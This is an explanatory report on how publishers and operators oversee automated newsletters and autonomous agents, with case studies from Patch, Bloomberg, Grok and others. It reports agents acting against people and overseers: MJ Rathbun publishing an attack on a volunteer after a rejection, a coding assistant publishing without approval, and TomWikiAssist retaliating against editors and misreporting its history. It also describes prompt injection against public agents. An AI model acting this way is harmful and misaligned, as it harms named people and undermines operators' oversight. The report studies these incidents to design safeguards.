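Anthropic's staff can easily read one essay a week, but some companies send thousands of automated newsletters a week, and nobody reads every issue before it is sent. Most of these publishers decide beforehand which sources their software may use and which subjects it may cover, then rely largely on readers to report mistakes.

### Patch

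Patch is a profitable American publisher of local news. Axios' *Patch scales to 30,000 U.S. communities with AI newsletters* (2025) reports that Patch's AI newsletters had 400,000 subscribers within months of launching. Columbia Journalism Review's *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (2026) puts the total at nearly a million across 14,000 communities. Patch starts a newsletter as soon as one person in a town signs up. An earlier version that paid people to choose the stories ended in 2023 because it was not viable.

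Each Patch newsletter has five news stories, with a headline, a brief summary and a link for each. It also lists local events, the weather and social media posts from accounts such as the police and fire departments. Patch vets the websites and accounts in advance. The software also groups articles about the same event so that one event doesn't fill several places, according to ZenML's *Scaling Local News Coverage with AI-Powered Newsletter Generation*, a summary of an interview with Patch's chief executive, Warren St. John. In Georgia, an editor can add breaking news to any of the newsletters. St. John told Columbia Journalism Review that Patch tries to keep niche or divisive subjects, such as local politics, out of the newsletters.

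Vetting sources is a form of oversight that takes very little work, because one check covers everything the newsletters later take from a source. But it doesn't prevent a summary from misstating an accurate article. Avoiding politics also leaves some serious risks. For example, a newsletter may repeat a police department's post that names someone, and that person may be released without charge after the email has gone out.

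Patch's best-known error is confusing places. About a third of American communities share their name with one in another state, ZenML reports, so Patch built a list that matches each town to its local publishers. Some stories still go to the wrong town, and St. John says Patch hears "It's the wrong Springfield" at least a few times a week.

That is a small number of complaints for 14,000 newsletters that come out at least twice a week. Ten a week would be one for every 2,800 issues. But few readers would notice a wrong closing time, even though anyone who lives in Springfield can tell when a story is about a different Springfield. The average newsletter has only about 70 subscribers, so there may be nobody who knows the right answer and writes in to correct it. Readers also complain that many links lead to paywalled articles. St. John defends these links as support for local news, but readers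 who can't open an article can't check the summary against it.

Readers are even less likely to report an omission. When Columbia Journalism Review looked at the newsletter for Frederick, Maryland, the top story was about a meeting of an obscure public panel, and another story came from a high school newspaper. The newsletter included nothing from the city's main newspaper, an omission St. John said was unintentional. Someone who relies on the newsletter for local news would not know what it had left out.

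### Good Daily

Good Daily was a network of local newsletters that one software developer, Matthew Henderson, ran from New York. KUNC's *Two Colorado cities are targets of AI-generated newsletters from NYC* (2025) quotes an investigation by Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, which found newsletters in 355 cities and towns. Automated agents chose and summarised local stories, then edited, approved and published the text. Even at two minutes an issue, Henderson would have needed almost 12 hours a day to read them all.

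Most of the faults that reporters found in Good Daily were outside its news summaries, so a reviewer who checked only the summaries' accuracy would have missed them. All 355 newsletters carried the same seven testimonials, supposedly from local residents, and none disclosed that language models wrote the summaries. Limestone Post, a magazine in Bloomington, Indiana, found that a story about safe streets displayed more than 4,000 likes and 833 comments, although readers had no way to like or comment on anything. People also received newsletters they had not asked for, and Good Daily did not require new subscribers to confirm their addresses. Limestone Post still thought the Bloomington newsletter did a good job of directing readers to the town's scattered news outlets.

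The network came to light because a local journalist passed an issue of one newsletter to Deck and both suspected that AI had written it. In Blum's *Reporter exposes network of AI-generated ‘local’ newsletters*, Deck explains that he found the other newsletters by searching for the exact words of the testimonials. He identified the company behind them by making a $5 donation and tracing the charge. The newsletters gave only a generic contact address, so a resident who found a false statement would have had little idea who was responsible for it.

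6AM City, a larger newsletter publisher, bought Good Daily in July 2025, according to eBiz Facts' *He Built 350+ AI Local Newsletters*. It made Henderson its vice president of engineering and said the newsletters would gradually adopt its editorial standards. According to an article reposted by Caribbean Focus, the company also planned to stop covering crime and politics, and to hire full-time staff for a newsletter once it had 5,000 to 10,000 subscribers and some revenue. In 2026, *400 Newsletters. No Staff. Real Profit*, from the trade newsletter Letter Operators, reported that the company was running more than 400 newsletters without editorial staff, for less than a dollar a day each. At $30 an hour, a two-minute review of each issue would cost a dollar, more than doubling the cost of running a newsletter.

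Banning subjects takes almost no work per issue. Dropping crime, for example, removes many of the stories that could defame someone, which reduces the average harm of a bad item (H in the earlier formula). But bans can also leave a town that has no other news outlet without coverage of its council.

### Small publishers that automate the whole process

Makers of small newsletters tend to give more detail about how they work. *How I Built an Autonomous AI Newsletter Pipeline* (Pax, 2026) describes AI Agents Weekly, which comes out three times a week despite its name. A program collects 70 to 80 articles from news feeds, and a language model gives each one up to ten points for relevance, ten for depth and ten for practical use. A second model writes the new issue from the 8 to 10 articles that score above 20, using the previous issue as a style guide. A program then sends it. Running the models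 costs about ten cents an issue.

All checking happens before the writing, so nothing compares the finished text with the articles. The writing model receives only each article's title, web address and summary, and may fill the gaps with guesses. Pax would now add a human review, because even a two-minute scan would catch the occasional off-topic article. That scan would not catch a plausible but false figure. At $30 an hour, scanning 12 issues a month would cost $12, while the whole newsletter costs about $8.

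The agent that writes *I am AI* also checks each finished draft and grades its own past predictions. Self-checking can enforce simple requirements, such as a link for every story, but it is a weak test of accuracy.

Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site, uses separate agents to check its stories. Kahn (2026) explains in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* that two agents using models from different companies gather the news each morning. The system chooses and writes the stories, and verifying agents can block any that seem wrong. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not approve individual stories. He bans crime and court reporting, medical advice and anything that identifies a child. He accepts responsibility for errors and says the strictest rules apply where his responsibility is greatest. These bans work like vetoes decided in advance,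 so they don't depend on a reviewer's attention.

Checking a claim against a source can miss an error if other sources disagree. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026), written by an AI journalist under human review, describes an obituary on the Croatian site Moj Kraj. The software found a source that gave Friday as the day a film teacher died and missed another that gave Saturday. The publisher corrected the obituary after the Croatian Film Association contacted him, two days after it appeared. A checking agent should therefore also search for evidence against each claim.

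### Choosing which items a person reads

Nicholas De Leon, who runs the Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time, reviews only some of what it publishes. The morning roundup draws on existing reporting and official releases, and he doesn't read it before it goes out. For town meetings that no one else has covered, software transcribes the audio and drafts a report, which he compares with the transcript, edits and approves. He therefore spends his review time on stories with no earlier reporting to rely on. But he told a podcast that the transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, and comparing a report with a faulty transcript won't reveal those errors. He would need to check names against the recording or an official list.

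In one case, according to The Sam Ellis Show, a coding assistant bypassed this arrangement and published a feature on proposed school closures without De Leon's specific approval. The feature included a school that the district had already taken off the list, a serious error. De Leon now requires the assistant to get explicit approval before it changes anything readers can see. It would be safer not to give the assistant the publishing password.

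De Leon also tested software that decides whether his video-game site should email companies. Two requests about one story went to a company's merchandise help desk, and a third concerned a story he had dropped. He added checks that the address is a press contact and that the company doesn't already have an open request. If the model can't decide, the email stays in drafts. Such checks would suit any agent that does outreach.

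Ryan Merket of RuntimeWire, an American technology site, spends his time judging whether stories are worth publishing. He found a disclosure about misbehaving OpenAI agents in the transcript of a conference talk, decided it was newsworthy and gave it to his AI system. The system checked it against official material and other records, and published the first version about six minutes later. Kahn reports that this was three hours before Wired magazine published its story. RuntimeWire would still have been first after an hour of careful editing, but Merket could not have known that in advance, and with this kind of story any delay risks letting another outlet publish first.

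Daily News, which sells software for running local news sites, checks articles after publication. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* reports that 34 of its 45 publications had a human editor in December 2026 and the other 11 were labeled as having no local editor yet. One editor spends four to six hours a day on three of the publications. An AI system scores each published article internally for newsworthiness, sources cited and political leaning. None of these directly measures whether the article is true, and an article can cite several good sources and misstate them all.

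### Bloomberg's summaries and the Washington Post's podcasts

Large news organisations often have language models rewrite articles that journalists have already reported and edited. The source articles are therefore usually reliable, and most errors come from the rewriting.

Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries, The New York Times reported. One article correctly said when President Trump would announce tariffs on cars, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Bloomberg said its journalists could remove a summary before or after publication, and that 99% of summaries met its editorial standards.

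Bloomberg also said that it published thousands of stories a day, but the number with summaries is not public. If it were 500 a day, ten weeks would produce 35,000 summaries. If 1% of those were faulty, there would be 350, about ten times the number corrected. Bloomberg may have produced far fewer summaries, many of the faults may have been too minor to correct, or nobody may have noticed most of them.

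In December 2025, The Washington Post launched AI-generated podcasts tailored to each listener's interests. The Post said one language model writes each script and a second checks it for accuracy. Within two days, Semafor reported that staff had found mispronounced names, invented or misattributed quotations, and a source's opinion presented as the newspaper's own. Semafor later reported that between 68% and 84% of scripts had failed to meet the Post's standards in three rounds of tests before the launch. The Post released the product anyway and called it experimental.

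Those percentages don't show how many faulty episodes people heard, and the Post has not published that number. Personalisation makes errors harder to find, because no editor can listen to every episode and two listeners may never hear the same sentence. It would be safer to have a person approve one short script per article and let the software only choose and order the scripts. The amount of review would then depend on the number of articles, not the number of listeners.

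### Older systems that filled in templates

Before language models were good enough to write news stories, news companies automated them with templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps that a program fills from data. The Associated Press (AP) began using templates for company earnings reports in July 2014 and went from about 300 such stories a quarter to about 3,000. Editors at first checked every story and recorded the errors. By October, AP was publishing most of the stories without a human check. This resembles Dodge's plan, which starts by checking every item until enough in a row have no errors, except that AP did little routine checking after the first stage.

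A template can work for months and then fail when something unusual happens. In July 2015, the Associated Press published an automated story that wrongly reported a 71% fall in Netflix's share price since the start of the year. The price had in fact roughly doubled, but Netflix had just split each share into seven, so each new share traded at about 29% of the original price. Checking more ordinary earnings stories would not have exposed this fault.

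The Los Angeles Times used a program to write reports from the United States Geological Survey's earthquake alerts. In June 2017, the program reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. A researcher had been correcting the old record, and a software error sent it out as a new alert dated 2025. The newspaper deleted its automated tweet and explained the mistake.

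Gannett, the largest American newspaper publisher, used automation for high school sports reports in 2023. One report contained placeholders where the names of the two teams' mascots should have been. Readers mocked it online, and Gannett paused the reports. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the company, now called USA Today Co., returned to AI two years later for several local sites near Boston.

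In the same year, the technology site CNET withdrew a different kind of system, an AI that had drafted 77 articles explaining personal finance. Human editors reviewed each article before publication. After the website Futurism pointed out serious errors, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53%. Many of the errors were minor, such as incomplete company names, but one article said that $10,000 saved at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year instead of $300. CNET did not say how many errors the editors had fixed before publication, so their catch rate can't be calculated from the audit. But the audit does show that reading every article is a weak safeguard if editors don't check the facts and arithmetic.

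### Bad input and bad generation

The table separates errors that came from the data or source material from errors that a language model introduced.

| Case | Check before publication | Origin of the error | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, wrong town | People vet sources, not issues | Input: article from another town | Readers complained |
| Moj Kraj obituary | Software compared claims with sources | Input: conflicting sources, one of them missed | An association contacted the publisher |
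| Bloomberg summaries | Journalists could remove them | Generation | Corrections on the articles |
| Washington Post podcasts | A second model vetted scripts | Generation | Staff complained |
| Associated Press, Netflix | No routine human check | Input: price not adjusted for the split | Published correction |
| Los Angeles Times earthquake | None before the automated tweet | Input: false alert | The Geological Survey withdrew the alert |
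| Gannett sports reports | None that caught the gaps | Input: missing team data | Readers mocked the report online |
| CNET articles | Human editors read every article | Generation | Another website, then an audit |

A few lines of code could have caught each of the three template errors. A program can hold an item if it contains a date in the future, an unfilled placeholder or a share price that has moved by more than half. These rules take no reviewer time and would be just as useful for checking a language model's input. Errors made in generating the text are harder to catch because a person or program has to compare each claim with the source.

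Language models can also hide bad input. The missing mascots in Gannett's report left gaps that any reader could see. A language model given the same incomplete data might have written a smooth sentence with an invented mascot, and only people who knew the teams would have noticed. An operator who replaces a template with a language model should therefore use a program to check that the data are complete before passing them to the model.

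### What commercial accounts leave out

Publishers choose which numbers to release, and they tend to choose numbers that attract advertisers. ZenML reports that 93.6% of reader ratings of stories in Patch's AI newsletters over six months were a thumbs-up. Patch asks readers whether a story is relevant, and most of them can't tell whether its summary is accurate. The percentage also excludes everyone who didn't rate a story, including people who had stopped opening the emails.

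Claims about size need similar care. Patch announced an expansion to 30,000 communities in 2025, but that number counted the communities where people could sign up. A year later, it had newsletters running in fewer than half of them. 6AM City said in 2025 that Good Daily's newsletters were on pace to pass a million subscribers by the end of the year. In 2026, the trade newsletter Letter Operators reported more than 500,000 recipients, so growth may have stalled, or Letter Operators may have repeated an old number. Some of the original subscribers had never signed up.

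Public accounts may also understate how much people contributed. GetPodcast's description of a September 2025 interview, *Patch's AI Experiment* (2025), says that Patch ran its newsletters without employing anyone to make them. But Local News Industry Pulse, summarising a Nieman Lab article, reports that Patch launched them with freelance curators, whom its public account left out. An operator who copied the system as advertised might therefore skip a stage of human work that helped it succeed.

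Small publishers seldom explain how they measured quality. Pax says the scoring model picks relevant articles about 85% as well as a human curator, but does not describe a test. Pax's cost figures are also inconsistent. Scoring 12 issues a month at two cents each comes to 24 cents, but the budget lists about $3 for the scoring model. People whose newsletters failed have little reason to write about them, so the published accounts come disproportionately from people who were pleased with the results.

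The most important missing figure is the number of unreported errors. Some reported errors are also missing from published corrections. After De Leon withdrew his feature on school closures, he put the replacement at the same web address without a note about the earlier version. He freely described the error on a podcast, but anyone counting corrections on his site would have missed it.

A publisher of Patch's size could measure its error rate with little effort, and would learn far more about accuracy than it would from a million subscribers' satisfaction score. It could pick 50 issues at random and have someone compare all 250 story summaries with the original articles, which would take 12.5 hours at three minutes each. If the checker found no errors, the rule of three would put the true error rate below about 1.2%, or somewhat higher if errors cluster within issues or the checker misses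 some.

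## Case reports of public posts that caused harm

Checking a random sample of an agent's posts can show how often it makes common errors, such as giving the wrong closing time in a newsletter summary, but will probably miss the rare post that attacks somebody. Most of what is known about such posts comes from case reports, which are accounts of single incidents by the people harmed, the operators or journalists. The records of three agents are detailed enough to follow each from set-up to shutdown: a coding agent that attacked a volunteer, the chatbot Grok on the social network X, and an agent that quarrelled with Wikipedia's editors.

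### MJ Rathbun's attack on a volunteer

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent whose anonymous operator wanted to see whether an AI could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent was assigned to find bugs, write fixes and submit them. The operator's account appears in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts by Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom the agent attacked. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. It scheduled its own tasks and had instructions to blog often about its work.

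The operator read the blog instead of receiving messages, so the only routine check on each post came after it was public. The agent's only escalations were reports of some comments from software maintainers, and these ended because the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

OpenClaw's default persona file describes the agent as "becoming someone" and invites it to update the file as it learns who it is. MJ Rathbun's version began "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Other lines urged the agent to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, but called everything else "fair game". The agent could rewrite the file but was supposed to tell its operator when it did. The operator did not know when the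 lines about free speech and not standing down were added.

In February 2026, the agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission because the project had reserved the task for human beginners. Matplotlib also required a person who understood the code to be involved in every contribution, so better code would not have changed the decision.

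DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* reports that about 30 minutes later, the agent commented under the closed submission with a link to a new post on its blog. The post was about 1,100 words long and named Shambaugh in its title. In it, the agent accused him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted his 25% speed gain but rejected the agent's 36%. Shambaugh writes in his first post, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), that the agent also called him insecure, searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

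The agent then published a log of the episode, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It has a section headed "Counterattack", lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned, and includes a plan to monitor whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". An operator who opened the blog that day could have seen from the titles alone that something was wrong.

Shambaugh found out quickly because the agent's comment was addressed to him. He spent hours that day writing a public reply. Even so, he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post.

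The operator says they did not order the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent told them about the negative feedback, they replied only "you should act more professional". This advice about tone left the post online, the persona file unchanged and the agent running. The agent published an apology the next day, but the attack stayed up. In *WTF*, Mossdorf quotes the agent's admission that it had "crossed a line".

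The agent ran for six more days and kept submitting code to other projects. The operator has not explained why they let it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator issued a statement offering Shambaugh an apology if the experiment had "personally harmed" him. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub became inactive.

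The simplest rule that would have caught the attack is to hold any post that names a person the agent has not written about before. A program could have applied this rule by checking only the post's title. Locking the persona file might have prevented the attack earlier, but only if the agent itself had written the file's combative lines. Pausing the agent at the first complaint would not have prevented the post, but the operator could then have taken it down before most people saw it.

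### Who was responsible for the post

With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public GitHub records. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. Nobody could have steered it by hand for that long. But in a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh acknowledges that the attack took only an hour or two, and that somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the time. The records are strong evidence that an agent was running, but much weaker evidence about who chose to attack him.

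Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are the judgements of one well-informed person, who was also the post's target. He supports the first explanation by pointing out that the agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. The operator's statement also has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes that the agent's posts lack, which suggests that different authors wrote them.

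However, the operator is anonymous, released no activity logs and could have invented the statement and the persona file. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story spread, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do alone, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do it.

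Even if the agent acted alone, its operator may have set it up to be combative. The misspelt lines about being a "God" and the "1st ammendment" look human-written, while others read like a model's writing. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several lines, the agent changed and added others, and nobody watched closely.

These possibilities call for different safeguards. A person reading drafts could have stopped an agent that acted alone, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it. Platforms have to plan for both. Operators who don't want to harm anyone can concentrate on agents that act alone, but they should not assume that they would recognise a dangerous persona file. Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary this one looked. It described a character in plain English, without the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

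### Grok's two failures on X

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public when users of X tag it in a post. Its replies are not low-stakes because so many people see them. Its failures show how a single change to an agent's instructions can affect everything it writes afterwards.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it received with each request. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, such as one about why business software is hard to replace.

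Users and journalists noticed the pattern and shared screenshots. xAI published its explanation the following night. The company said the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed its review process, but it did not name the person. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but these were not independent evidence because a model cannot observe who edits its prompt.

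Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unapproved prompt change for a problem in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May failure, xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Mandatory review would have caught the May change earliest, but if one employee can bypass it, it works only when everyone chooses to follow it.

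The next failure began less than two months later, when xAI updated software upstream of Grok at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update introduced outdated code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", according to the company, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says it noticed the problem that morning. The company paused Grok's replies, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions the same day. The faulty code was active for 16 hours, according to a copy of the company's statement in *Groks instructies*.

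xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) quotes the result. Three instructions were responsible: to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply "just like a human" and keep it engaging. An editor might have approved the last two without a second thought. But in a thread of hateful posts, they led Grok to match the hate.

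Someone therefore has to check what the model writes when given the instructions, not just read them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". xAI tested Grok before release, including against the range of personas found on X, but it is unclear from its statement whether it repeated those tests for the 7 July update. Testing the updated system on a few hateful threads would probably have caught the fault earliest.

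The incident also affected later answers. A week afterwards, xAI reported that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname and searched the internet when users asked for one. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the searches found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". An operator who retracts a bad post should therefore check what the agent finds when it searches for itself.

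### Reviewing after every change

A new instruction is included in every request to the model, so it can spoil a large share of the output at once. It also restarts the count of clean items. Review is therefore most valuable just after a change, and is best done on drafts that nobody else will see.

For a reviewer who reads every draft, the earlier formula puts the chance of catching at least one bad item in n drafts at 1 − (1 − sq)^n, where q is the share of items that the change makes bad and s is again the catch rate. Setting this to 95% gives

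n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − sq)

The table uses the earlier catch rate of 70%, which may be too low for faults as blatant as Grok's. The last column shows how long the social account's operator would wait on average if they published without testing and checked a random 10% of posts.

| Share of items that turn bad | Drafts to read after the change | Average wait with 10% sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 6 days |
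| 20% | 20 | 14 days |
| 5% | 85 | 57 days |

Twenty drafts at a minute each take 20 minutes. The operator can produce them by switching off the changed agent's posting tool and giving it old questions and threads.

The choice of threads matters as much as the number. Almost any sample would have exposed Grok's fault in May because it appeared under unrelated topics. The July fault depended much more on what users had already posted. If one thread in 50 is hateful, 20 threads chosen at random have a 67% chance of containing no hateful ones. The test set should therefore deliberately include difficult cases: a rejection, an insult, a loaded political question and a thread full of abuse. A mock rejection might have shown MJ Rathbun's operator how the agent would respond to a real one.

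Changing the model, persona file or memory can matter as much as changing the prompt. Changing the software that combines them can too, as xAI found in July. To detect such changes, the publishing software can store a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the contents of each approved file and setting. If a fingerprint no longer matches, the software holds all posts until somebody has run the test. This works whether the agent, a colleague or an automatic update made the change, as long as the agent cannot alter the approved copies.

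Memory needs a looser rule because it changes in almost every session, and holding posts after every change would mean reviewing everything. The operator could instead read a weekly list of changes and have the software hold posts only when a new entry names a person or reads like an instruction. Changes to persona files are instead easy to miss, because an agent can turn a mild character into a combative one through many small edits that each look harmless. The reviewer should compare the current file with the version they first approved rather than last week's.

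A company that hosts a model may update it without changing the model's name, leaving no record of the change on the operator's computer. Running the same 20 test threads every month would reveal a large shift and require little beyond 20 minutes of the reviewer's time.

### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest timeline. The account belonged to an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. Its operator, an executive at a financial firm, thought Wikipedia lacked important material that the agent could supply. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that the agent said it chose the articles and made its edits without human approval.

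Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as a model's and flagged it on 6 March. The agent admitted it was an AI agent, and an editor blocked it for running as an unapproved bot. Several days later, the same editor asked on the account's discussion page what the agent's purpose had been. It answered at length and, without being asked, gave what it said was its operator's full name.

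Another editor then tried to stop the agent, which filed a formal complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment and asking uninvolved editors to take the matter further. In response, Wikipedia's editors removed its access to the discussion page, so it continued on its own blog and on Moltbook. In one blog post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent complained of being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen the articles.

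The blog is an unreliable record. In it, the agent called the block fair but presented the editors as hostile and, as The Wikipedian points out, left out the complaint it had filed. The agent also wrote that it had been editing "for weeks", but The Wikipedian's timeline shows less than a week of editing before volunteers flagged it. An operator who relied on the agent's version would have poorly understood what went wrong.

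The operator knew at least part of what was happening. He told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the posts are weak evidence that agents retaliate on their own. He also called the ban an overreaction. An editor found signs in the agent's public code that the operator had changed it between two attempts to stop the agent.

The block ended the editing, but the blogging shows that a block on one site does little to restrain an agent with accounts elsewhere. The damage was modest. The agent took up volunteers' time, criticised them in public and exposed its operator's name. Having a person read a community's rules and approve the agent's first contribution there would have caught the problem earliest. The next best safeguard would be to pause the agent on every platform as soon as one blocks it.

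### How replies can hijack an account

An agent that answers people has to read what they write, and models cannot reliably tell text they should discuss from instructions they should follow. An attacker can therefore try to hijack an account by posting a reply that the agent treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a password, and other readers may see only an odd comment or a joke.

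Grok's July failure was a partial hijacking in this sense. Users could influence what the account published under its own name through what they wrote in a thread, although they did not gain control of it. Musk said afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant" with users.

A Wikipedia editor used a similar weakness to protect the site. The editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude models, and TomWikiAssist stopped responding. A second attempt failed, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code after the first. The editors had good reason to stop the agent, but anyone else who could post on that page could have stopped it the same way.

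The best protection is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Software can restrict it to replying in the thread where somebody addressed it, and prevent it from starting new threads, editing its own files or messaging other people. It should also start afresh for each thread and save none of the thread's text to memory, so that an injected instruction cannot influence later replies.

Detecting a hijacking is harder. A reviewing model that reads the whole thread can be manipulated in the same way as the agent that wrote the reply. If it sees only the reply, it may approve "Yes, exactly" when the agent has just agreed with a slur. A program could hold for human review any short reply that expresses agreement, and any reply that copies an unusual phrase from the thread or abruptly changes the subject.

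### Warning signs that should pause an agent

A program's rules on naming private people should be stricter for some channels than for others. Any new name in a coding agent's blog post is unusual enough to justify holding the post. A local newsletter names musicians and shopkeepers in every issue, so its operator would do better to hold only items that combine a name with criticism or an accusation.

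MJ Rathbun's attack and TomWikiAssist's complaints both followed a rejection, which can be a refused submission, a deleted post or a block. Agents that submit work to strangers are rejected often, so pausing after every rejection would leave them little time to work. The software could instead hold only items that mention the rejection or the person responsible. MJ Rathbun's operator had about half an hour between the rejection and the attack, which is too short to rely on someone checking their messages but long enough for an automatic hold.

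A burst of activity is also informative, but the total number of items is a poor way to detect one. MJ Rathbun worked around the clock for 59 hours, most of them uneventful, but published three items about one person within about two hours: the attack, the comment linking to it and the log of the dispute. In May, Grok returned to a single subject whatever users asked, and the AI Village's Christmas emails were a burst of near-identical messages. It would be reasonable to hold the third item about the same person or dispute within a day.

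Complaints from outsiders are the last sign to appear, after the harm has begun, but they are the hardest to explain away. They need to reach a person directly, because an agent may summarise a complaint as wrongly as it summarises anything else. MJ Rathbun's operator heard about the criticism from the agent. The agent's profile should give an address that a human reads. When a complaint arrives, the operator should pause the agent and hide the post before working out who is right. For the social account, a day's pause means five fewer posts.

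Any one of these signs justifies holding an item, and two together justify pausing the whole agent. That rule would have paused MJ Rathbun when it drafted its first attack, which named a new person and reacted to a rejection. A routine post thanking a maintainer for accepting a fix would be held until someone read it, but the agent could keep working.

### What case reports cannot establish

Nobody can work out from these cases how often agents attack people, because the number of agents running is uncertain. One known attack in February 2026 would mean a rate of one per 1,000 agents that month if 1,000 agents with similar freedom were running, but one per 100,000 if 100,000 were. The number of attacks is also uncertain, since only some become known.

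Shambaugh was an unusually well-prepared target because he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, recognised his attacker as one and had time to publish a reply. Someone without those advantages might have said nothing or blamed a human. Agents that successfully hide what they are don't appear in case reports. According to ForkLog, the editor who blocked TomWikiAssist said that Wikipedia had been "very fortunate" that the agent was open about what it was. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent that had hidden its location and ignored warnings.

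Incident databases have the same gap because they collect what people submit. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is one of several reports filed under a single incident, so counting reports would exaggerate the number of attacks. Publicity can also add errors, as when the news site Ars Technica covered Shambaugh's story with quotations that an AI had made up.

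Causes are nearly as hard to establish as rates. xAI's explanation of the July failure is the best supported of these because the company could rerun Grok with and without particular instructions. However, xAI had an interest in the outcome, and its statement gives no figures. Nobody has a comparable test for MJ Rathbun. Its persona file may have caused the attack, but so may the model in use that day, something the agent had read on Moltbook, or chance.

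Every rule proposed after an incident also looks better in hindsight, because it is easy to find one that would have stopped a post whose contents are already known. The cases don't show how many harmless posts the same rule would hold, or how often existing rules have prevented an attack. An operator can measure how many harmless posts a rule would hold by trying it on ordinary posts, as with a reviewing model.

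Researchers could learn more about the cause of MJ Rathbun's attack by giving several models the published persona file, OpenClaw's default file, and versions with the combative lines removed one at a time. Each agent would receive the same rejection a hundred times, in a closed environment where its posts would not become public. The results would show which lines matter and how often a rejection leads to an attack. Even if none of a hundred runs produced an attack, the true rate could be about 3% per rejection, and an agent that submits code to strangers every day may receive a hundred rejections in a few months.

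## How newsrooms decide what to refer upward and what to stop

Newspapers and broadcasters have to publish quickly while stopping the rare story that would wrongly ruin somebody's reputation. They can't check everything equally closely, so they concentrate on a small part of what they publish. Their methods grew out of practice, and few newsrooms have measured how many bad stories each method stops. But an operator with an hour a week for review faces much the same problem, and newsrooms have worked on it for far longer.

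### Tiers of editing

In a typical newsroom, one editor reads routine copy, such as a notice about a road closure, for errors and style. Sensitive copy, such as a story about a builder who took deposits and vanished, also goes to a second editor or a lawyer. On a few subjects, the editor handling the story cannot approve it and must take it to a named senior person, which journalists call referral, or "referring up".

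Second edits are rare because a second reader can find only what the first one missed. Suppose that 1% of items are bad and that each reader independently catches 40% of the bad ones, the rate suggested earlier for factual errors. In 1,000 items, the first reader catches 4 of the 10 bad ones, and the second catches 2.4 of the remaining 6. If a careful reading takes five minutes and costs $2.50, the first reading is worth its cost when a bad item does more than $625 of harm on average, and the second when it does more than about $1,040. (This ignores good items that the readers wrongly stop.) The harm from a wrong date for a road closure is well below both figures, and the harm from a false accusation of theft is far above them. Two editors with the same training also tend to miss the same things, so a lawyer may catch more of the remaining errors than another editor would.

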